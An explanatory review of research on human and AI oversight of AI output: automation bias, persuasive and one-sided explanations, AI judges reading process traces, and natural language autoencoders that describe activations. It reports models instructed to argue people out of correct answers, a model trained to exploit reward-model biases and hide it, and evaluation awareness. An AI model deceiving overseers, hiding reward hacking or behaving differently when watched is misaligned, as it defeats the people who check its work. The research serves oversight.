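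Doctors may also give advice more weight because it comes from a machine. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, 283 palliative-care clinicians estimated whether patients would survive for two weeks. They all received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others from another clinician. The weight of advice was 0.12 higher among those who believed it came from an algorithm.

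### Time pressure, experience and confidence

With the countdown running, the AI's weight in the pathologists' estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of their own first estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Some of this shift may have been sensible, because the pathologists were less accurate without AI when they had to hurry. Less reliable first estimates would also raise the AI's weight in the regression even if nobody relied more on the AI.

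Overturned judgments were equally frequent with and without time pressure, at 19 out of 280 in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues report that earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether time pressure increases reliance on automation. Other kinds of pressure may not matter much either. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed the rate of automation-bias errors.

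Rosbach and colleagues compared experts' experience and confidence with their reliance on the AI, which they scored from 0 to 1. The score is the distance an expert's estimate moved, divided by that distance plus the distance still remaining to the AI's estimate. It fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. On a five-point confidence scale, it fell by 0.03 for each extra point in the first round and rose by 0.08 for each extra point in the AI round.

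These results have three limitations. Only two participants had less than five years' experience. The score ignores direction, so an expert who moves from 40% to 30% when the AI's answer is 70% scores 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2 despite moving away from it. Experts who settle on the AI's answer may feel surer of it, so confidence in the AI round may be a result of reliance. Pálfi and colleagues measured certainty before the advice appeared and found that more certain doctors moved less.

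Relying less on AI isn't always safer, since experienced people may be ignoring good advice as well as bad. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measures the effect of wrong advice more directly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

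| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions presumably improved some answers. The experiment did not test radiologists without suggestions, so the two effects can't be separated. Still, such low accuracy is hard to explain unless the wrong suggestions had a strong influence.

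### Reviewing an AI's suggested labels

Annotators, who label the data that AI models learn from, often check an AI's suggestions instead of starting from scratch. If they miss an error, it can end up in the training data of a later model. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 crowdworkers on such a task. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes language models had made on similar tables.

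They varied three things at random:

- whether people who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one;
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75.

They measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

People rejected fewer of the suggested figures when they had to correct each one they rejected. They missed more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% when they did not have to supply a correction. They seem mainly to have become more willing to accept suggestions, with no loss in their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. This could still be dangerous where missing an error is far worse than checking a correct answer twice. Beck and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by having one group judge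 the suggestions and another correct them.

The first three suggestions had no measurable effect on later judgments, so a bad start did not make people noticeably more vigilant. The bonus made no meaningful difference either, perhaps because it was small and few people could win it.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Some had answered questions about AI at least a week earlier, and those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. However, the mix of tables favoured sceptics because four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so rejecting everything would score 57% and accepting everything 43%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, sceptics might be less accurate overall, though they would still catch more of the errors.

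The type of error mattered most to whether people caught it. They caught about 82% of misspelled or made-up values, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A developer reviewing an agent's work might similarly notice a wrong number but miss an unsuitable method. Everyone in the experiment judged the tables with AI suggestions, so the results can't show whether the suggestions misled people or some tables were difficult to judge anyway.

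### Judgments about an AI's own behaviour

In these experiments, the AI gave advice about something other than its own work, such as a tissue sample or a table. An overseer who reads an agent's summary, by contrast, judges the agent by its own account. If the agent misunderstood its instructions, its work and its summary may contain the same mistake, and nothing in the summary would then look wrong. The Google DeepMind fact-checking experiments came somewhat closer to this situation because people judged sentences that an AI had written, but they did not have to decide whether an agent had stayed within its instructions.

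The advice in these experiments was also mostly a number or a label, while an agent's summary may make dozens of claims in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that the fluency of generative models increases automation bias, but reports finding no direct test of this. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias when the model's advice was wrong. The trial is evidence that language models can mislead professionals, but not that their fluency is the reason.

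Wrong advice was also common in these experiments, making up half of the advice about fictional patients and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions. An overseer might read a hundred accurate summaries before a seriously misleading one. Research that Goddard reviews suggests people rely more on automation after a long period without errors, so the experiments could understate how often an overseer would accept the misleading summary.

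In a direct test, experienced developers would read part of an agent's log and decide whether the agent had followed its instructions. They would then read a summary with one planted falsehood and decide again. A control group would judge the same log twice without a summary. The harm from the false summary would be measured as the share of correct first verdicts that became wrong in the first group, minus the same share in the control group.

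## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

An explanation can lead people to accept more of an AI's right answers by informing them, which raises their sensitivity (d′), or by merely persuading them, which shifts their criterion (c) towards acceptance.

### Readers who could not check the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) looked for people who could follow an explanation but would struggle to check the answer themselves. They recruited 125 high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges.

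Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants said whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 for every correct judgment. The experimenters assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace;
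- the answer with a short summary of the trace, written by another model;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which argued that it was correct;
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not.

After R1 had answered, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations. For the one-sided explanations, V3 was told to explain why R1's answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. V3 could write plausible explanations, but it could not report how R1 had reached its answer.

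The case against an answer could be weak. For an integral that R1 had solved correctly, V3 listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but R1 had made none of them.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
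| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Since half of the answers were wrong, someone who accepted answers at random would score 50%. (The accuracy figures differ by up to about a point from what the acceptance rates imply.)

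Palod and colleagues' figures do not support either of their two conclusions very well. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The headline against the numbers

In the paper's table, false trust was highest when participants saw only the answer, and every kind of explanation lowered it. Yet the paper's text says that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. A footnote acknowledges the discrepancy and suggests that people with limited knowledge could not tell right from wrong when they saw only an answer. But participants in the other groups had the same limited knowledge, so this would mean that the explanations helped.

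Two-sided explanations, summaries and traces all led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though for traces the difference on wrong answers was only 0.2 percentage points. Palod and colleagues, however, describe the two-sided explanation as the only one that did both.

Sensitivity and criterion make the comparison clearer. For the two-sided explanation, the acceptance rates of 67.7% and 46.9% correspond to z-values of 0.459 and −0.078, so

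d′ = 0.459 − (−0.078) ≈ 0.54

c = −½ (0.459 − 0.078) ≈ −0.19

The same calculation for the other conditions gives:

| What people saw | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who read traces separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read two-sided explanations, so both groups reached 60.4% accuracy. The trace readers were just more willing to say "correct". If they had kept the same sensitivity (d′) but been as cautious as the two-sided group, they would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, almost exactly as that group did.

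The averages also don't suggest that one-sided explanations only made people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong. The one-sided group accepted 74% of right answers. If its d′ had been the same as the answer-alone group's, it would have accepted about 69% of wrong answers, but it accepted 58%. For traces, the corresponding figures are 70% and 54%.

All of these comparisons are uncertain because each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even if every judgment were independent, the margin of error for a difference in d′ between two groups would be about ±0.5, and the largest difference in the table is 0.41. The true margin is wider because each person made eight judgments, and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. The share of wrong answers accepted fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, a drop of 7.3 points with a margin of error of about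 ±14. The clearest effect is that people accepted more right answers when they saw a trace, but even that increase barely exceeds its margin of error.

Caution also leads people to reject right answers, and how many they reject depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an AI gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and people accept them at the rates in the experiment. Readers of two-sided explanations would accept about 7 fewer wrong answers than readers of traces, but would reject about 66 more right ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

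### Knowing the subject and feeling helped

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Two-sided explanations worked best for people who thought they might solve it given more time. This group judged 64.0% of answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. People who said they could not solve the problem did slightly better with traces (58.9%) than with two-sided explanations (56.7%).

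People who said they knew the solution immediately were right less often when the answer came with arguments on both sides (61.5%) than when they saw the answer alone (80.0%). Seeing a list of possible mistakes may have led some of them to abandon a sound judgment. These subgroups are very small, but the result is a reason not to show such arguments to everyone.

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had made up afterwards, and for 56.5% of the traces, which at least came from the model that produced the answer. Ratings like these measure how plausible an explanation seems rather than how accurately it describes the way the AI reached its answer.

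People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). A feeling of understanding may have misled them. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may instead have called it helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

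### Arguments on both sides

Two-sided explanations appeal to researchers who doubt that a model can faithfully explain itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to test. In medicine, for example, a model might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking work, people who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts did no better than people without help.

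Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested arguments on questions people can already answer. They took 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and chose one right and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. People read one or both of the arguments about an answer, then rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

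| Arguments shown | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | Gap | General: right answer | General: wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument brought the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together, including arguments on both sides. An argument in favour of a right answer made people rate it lower. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it less convincing, because readers wonder why it needs an argument.

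The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants, so some of the difference could have another cause. A smaller gap between averages means lower sensitivity only if the individual ratings are equally spread out in both cases. But the pattern resembles the one among people who said they knew how to solve the science problems. Opposing arguments may help people who have little other information but confuse those who already have a good answer.

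### Convincing cases for wrong answers

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) showed in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* that language models could, on request, write explanations that make wrong answers look right. They chose a tempting but wrong answer to each of 500 common-sense questions and told a model to convince an audience that the answer was definitely correct. Crowdworkers rated from 1 to 5 how convincing the answer was, with and without the explanation.

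GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53. The increases were much smaller for Claude (3.66 to 3.72) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (3.74 to 3.84). These increases are a poor guide to which model was most persuasive, because the ratings without explanations already differed a lot, even though the answers appear to have been the same.

The crowdworkers rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. The explanations seem to have misled people mainly by leaving things out. Ajwani and colleagues used another model to look for persuasive techniques in 100 of them, and it found selective evidence in 79. An overseer who checked such an explanation sentence by sentence might find every sentence true and still accept a wrong answer.

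These models are long out of date, and they were following instructions to mislead. But training a model on human approval can also make its errors harder for evaluators to spot.

Later experiments tested whether such text changes people's decisions as well as their ratings. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some people also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

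The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and stronger persuasion did not increase this further. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people's reliance on wrong predictions rose about as much as their reliance on right ones, or more, which fits the idea that explanations mainly persuade. Reliance on wrong predictions rose even though participants learned the correct answer after every case.

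### Arguing people out of a correct answer

A conversation can be more persuasive than a fixed explanation, because the AI can respond to whatever doubt the person raises. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Students then discussed some of their answers with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. Students were warned that the AI might be wrong.

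The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test. Its last question was one that each student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. On this question, the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some students could chat with it for up to five minutes, while others saw only a message saying that the wrong answer was correct. On the four earlier questions, the model had argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one, and half of the students had learned the right answer after each question.

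The table gives the share of students who ended up with the wrong answer.

| Earlier experience | Conversation | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI always right, student told the truth each time | 67% | 25% |
| AI always wrong, student told the truth each time | 21% | 6% |
| AI always right, student not told | 38% | 19% |
| AI always wrong, student not told | 48% | 16% |
| All students | 42% | 17% |

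Arguments were therefore far more effective than bare answers at turning people away from something they knew. Without feedback, students showed no sign of having learned that the AI had misled them four times in a row, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, they became much more wary of an AI that had been wrong, but they were very vulnerable to being misled when an AI that had been right began arguing for wrong answers.

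Students were also poor at working out why an AI was wrong. In the first experiment, where everyone received feedback, those who had talked to the AI that was always wrong rated it as often incorrect. Yet they thought honest mistakes and instructions to mislead were about equally likely reasons for its errors. An overseer who mistakes deception for ordinary error might fix the wrong problem.

These results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary explanation, because Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to invent evidence. An agent explaining its work has no such instruction, although it may still produce a one-sided defence.

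### When readers can check the argument

Arguments for true answers had an advantage in some conditions. Jones and colleagues looked at the first question students discussed in the first two experiments, when the AI had no track record yet. Students who disagreed with the AI had initially felt very sure of their own answers, but they switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong.

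That difference disappeared for the questions students had felt least sure about. On the last question of the first experiment, they switched 76% of the time when the AI was right and 82% when it was wrong. The difference never appeared when the AI gave answers without arguments, so the arguments must have contained some useful information, but students seem to have needed knowledge of their own to use it. That would make explanations less useful for overseeing AI systems on problems that people can't solve.

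The strongest evidence that explanations can inform people comes from a task in which readers can check the arguments line by line. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI had been right six times out of ten.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
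|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer with expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read the AI's explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the gain can't come from persuasion alone. They were also the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy, but they left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

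Each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports exactly the same test statistic for error correction and overall accuracy, so one is probably a copying mistake. The improvement in accuracy, from 48.5% to 72.5%, is still large.

The result did not hold for visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel of a pattern. In a separate experiment with 100 people, accuracy rose from 24.6% without help to between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI's answer. Showing more information beside the answer did not significantly change accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people who read its explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities, though this difference could also be due to chance.

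In a smaller experiment on the same kind of puzzle, Cohen and colleagues revealed the AI's help one step at a time. Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left their confidence about the same. Reading its explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

One likely reason for the contrast is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to test the explanation. If the AI's explanation is that the passage rules out an option, the reader can check the passage. To check a description of a visual pattern, the reader has to translate it back into shapes, and most readers could not check the important steps at all in the exam problems that Palod and colleagues used. No experiment has varied only how checkable an explanation is, so the difference between tasks could have other causes. If this reason is right, an agent's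 explanation would help an overseer more by pointing to something in the log that they can open than by reading well.

### AI overseers reading process traces

Developers also use AI models to check the work of other AI models, and many worry that a detailed account of careful work will fool the model doing the checking. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) with five models, 19 tasks and 4,551 judgments. Each task was to check whether a recommended restaurant met several requirements, such as being a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The recommendation either met every requirement or failed one, and when it failed, one of the reviews supplied with it always showed the error.

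The recommendation came with one of four traces, which here means an account of the steps that the recommending model had supposedly taken:

- no trace;
- a four-step summary;
- a detailed walk through each requirement;
- the same walk with an added claim to have double-checked one requirement, which was false whenever the recommendation was wrong.

The experimenters wrote the traces from templates, so they could vary the account while leaving the recommendation and the evidence unchanged.

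The five models together rejected 99.3% of faulty recommendations when given no trace and 100% when given the most elaborate one, so the traces did not mislead them into accepting faulty recommendations. But three of the models also began to reject more of the correct recommendations. In some conditions, each review had a label showing which restaurant it described, and these labels made a considerable difference.

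| Correct recommendations rejected | No trace, no labels | Most elaborate trace, no labels | No trace, labels | Most elaborate trace, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less. Without labels, Opus 4.6's rate rose from 22% to 30% and Opus 4.7's from 26% to 37%, but this upward trend could be due to chance.

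Pooled over the five models without labels, d′ was 2.42 with no trace and 2.68 with the most elaborate one. The criterion, where positive values again mean reluctance to accept, rose from 0.94 to 1.58, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The models could still tell good recommendations from bad ones, but they were more reluctant to accept any.

The models' stated reasons partly explain this. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections without labels, the model said it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding labels eliminated that complaint. In many of the remaining rejections, a model had treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it. More elaborate traces still led to more wrongful rejections in the three susceptible models, perhaps because each extra claim gave them something else to confirm.

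A developer could not have caught the worst of these errors by looking for low confidence. Qwen's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

Chen and colleagues did not test people, who might react differently. Their models were told to verify each claim and could read every review in full, whereas people under time pressure often skip available evidence, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator did. The supplied documents also always contained the evidence needed to find the error. When the documents do not expose an error, a trace might still hide it from both models and people. Two of the five models hardly reacted, so the result does not describe AI overseers in general either.

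People and models can also respond differently to the same text. Palta and colleagues gave the same common-sense questions and arguments to 17 language models. An argument for a right answer lowered people's plausibility ratings by 0.26 points on the social questions and 0.44 on the general ones, but raised the models' average ratings on both.

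## Whether readers can trust a text account of a model's internal state

Explanations helped people most with logic questions, where they could check each step against the passage. Readers can't check a description of an activation this way, because the activation is a list of numbers that they can't interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the list has 3,584 numbers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns this list into a few short paragraphs of English. Of all the accounts that overseers read, these descriptions are the most like a police composite, because the reader can't compare them with the original.

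### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method, which they developed at Anthropic. It uses three copies of one language model:

1. The target stays unchanged. Researchers run text through it and record its activation at one point in the text, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
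2. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces its own list of numbers.

If h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the training loss is the average squared distance between them:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

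FVE = 1 − L / V

Here V is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no more accurate than giving the mean activation every time, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Even at 0.7, the squared error is 30% of V, so a typical reconstruction is off by about 55% (√0.3) of an activation's usual distance from the mean.

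The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression and the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to better reconstructions.

The loss rewards any text the reconstructor can decode, even if it is false or unreadable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbalizer and reconstructor on short summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of a passage. This "warm start" brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this early style.

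The readable English therefore comes from the warm start and the penalty. For the warm start, Claude wrote summaries from the passages alone, without the activations, so the verbalizer first learned to describe a model's state from another model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

An experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner shows how weakly the reconstruction loss rewards truth. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that they started one natural language autoencoder (NLA) from plausible summaries and another from implausible ones. The two ended with almost the same fraction of variance explained, 0.70 and 0.68, but an AI judge found 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. The first had started at 21%, so training on reconstruction had made its claims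 less plausible.

### What Anthropic found with the texts

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA texts referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the texts kept mentioning the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

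Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The hypothesis came from the NLA, but the evidence was in files that anyone on the team could open. Removing those examples and retraining would test more directly whether they caused the problem.

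In another case, researchers checked the NLA texts against attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem by running code, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and the attribution graphs supported this account.

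The texts are probably most valuable for showing what a model does not say. A model that suspects it is in a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, describes a search for unspoken suspicion. Researchers read the NLA texts from 50 random points in each response and counted the model as aware of being tested if an AI grader found signs of awareness in any of them. The rate was under 1% in ordinary use, 26% on a popular coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, in which Claude never voiced any suspicion.

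Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these figures are not the probability that the model believes it is in a test. Because one text out of 50 is enough to count as awareness, a rate of 26% could come from as few as one text in about 190. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it.

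No one can directly observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect those beliefs. Adding a pattern associated with testing to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations.

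*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that these checks show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. A state that represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark could respond to the same changes. None of the checks establishes that the state is a suspicion of being tested, which is how the texts describe it. The checks still make the measure useful for comparing one evaluation with another.

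### Automated auditors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a stricter test on a model whose hidden motive they knew. Earlier researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it did. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

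An AI agent then had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviour. Without the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools, according to Anthropic. The NLA didn't help them find significantly more of the individual quirks. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented study, they did well by searching alone, and the NLA added nothing. When they could also search the later training data, they mostly looked there for the cause, and the NLA raised their success rate.

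It's unclear how much of this success came from reading activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it may already have contained information about the invented study. Denamganaï cites other research in which verbalizers' reports often reflected information from the verbalizer itself instead of the target. An auditor looking for a motive trained into the model can mostly ignore this problem, but it is serious for one who wants to find out what the model was representing at a particular moment.

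In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found other hidden information in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They asked it to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, wording each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original document, so it apparently had information that it couldn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did even better from the documents alone, so an overseer with a capable AI assistant may learn less from the NLA than these results suggest.

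The texts were less useful for working out why a model gave an answer. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, a judge used an NLA text to decide whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Scores did not rise after early training, and none of their improvements to the method helped. They also cite research in which NLAs gave no advantage over reading the transcript for predicting whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Overseers often need this kind of information, because explaining what caused an answer partly means saying what would have changed it.

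### Claims that the source does not support

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. An AI judge split each NLA text into claims and compared them with the passage that produced the activation. Another judge saw only the NLA text and answered questions about the passage, such as its topic or tense. It also tried to pick the passage's real continuation from ten options.

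| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the passage answered correctly | Real continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

An NLA text can be both informative and wrong. In one example, the passage said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the man's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA text correctly showed that someone's real name was coming up, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A reader could learn from this what the sentence was about and pick the right continuation, but would get the man's name wrong.

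Training doesn't remove such errors, partly because an invented name can still improve the reconstruction. It conveys that the passage concerns a person's name, and perhaps roughly how that name sounds. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three models in the standard way, confabulation rose along with the FVE. The FVE had correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 with an index that combined unsupported claims and writing faults. These correlations are weaker evidence of a link than they appear, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be strongly correlated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat during standard training.

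Lek and colleagues also measured how a text about the wrong passage affects a reader. They paired similar passages that gave different answers to the same question, as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" would if the question were who lent the book. With no text, the AI judge gave each answer a probability of about 50%. Late in training, the right NLA text raised the probability of the correct answer to between 68% and 82%, while the text for the other passage lowered it to between 8% and 20%. (These are geometric averages calculated from the study's log scores, which give extra weight to very low probabilities.) The wrong text clearly moved the judge, but the judge had no other evidence, unlike a witness who sees a misleading composite or an auditor who has read the transcript.

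### Unsupported by the source and false about the model

A claim can be missing from the source text and still be true of the model's state. If an English prompt never mentions the user's native language, a judge would count "the user is a Russian speaker" as unsupported, yet this theme led Anthropic to its faulty training data. A model can associate ideas, make guesses and plan words that appear nowhere in the text so far, and overseers want NLAs largely because the transcript doesn't show these things.

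Conversely, a claim may be true of the passage even though the activation does not represent it, in which case the verbalizer has either produced it by chance or filled in a detail that usually goes with the topic.

The range of 76% to 93% that Lek and colleagues found shows that the texts contain many confident details that a reader should not take literally. It doesn't show that three quarters or more of what NLAs report about a model's thinking is false, because the study did not score claims about the model's hidden computation or predictions about later text. Without a way to check claims about the model's thinking, there is no good reason to assume that they are more accurate than the details that were scored. It's hard to see how three different names for one man could all be faithful, except as a sign that the model's state did not specify a name.

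### Training for fewer unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues argue that the usual training loss fails to reward some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, always with length 1. A text that says "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, and so is the average of all four directions. If the reconstruction must also have length 1, its lowest expected loss is

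2 − 2m

where m is the length of the average of the remaining possibilities. Since m is 0 with or without the text, the loss is 2 either way, and the text earns no reward.

An alternative method, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove it with help from the text. If the noisy version lies between north and east, the text "east or west" now helps a great deal because it rules out north. The verbalizer's reward combines results over many levels of noise.

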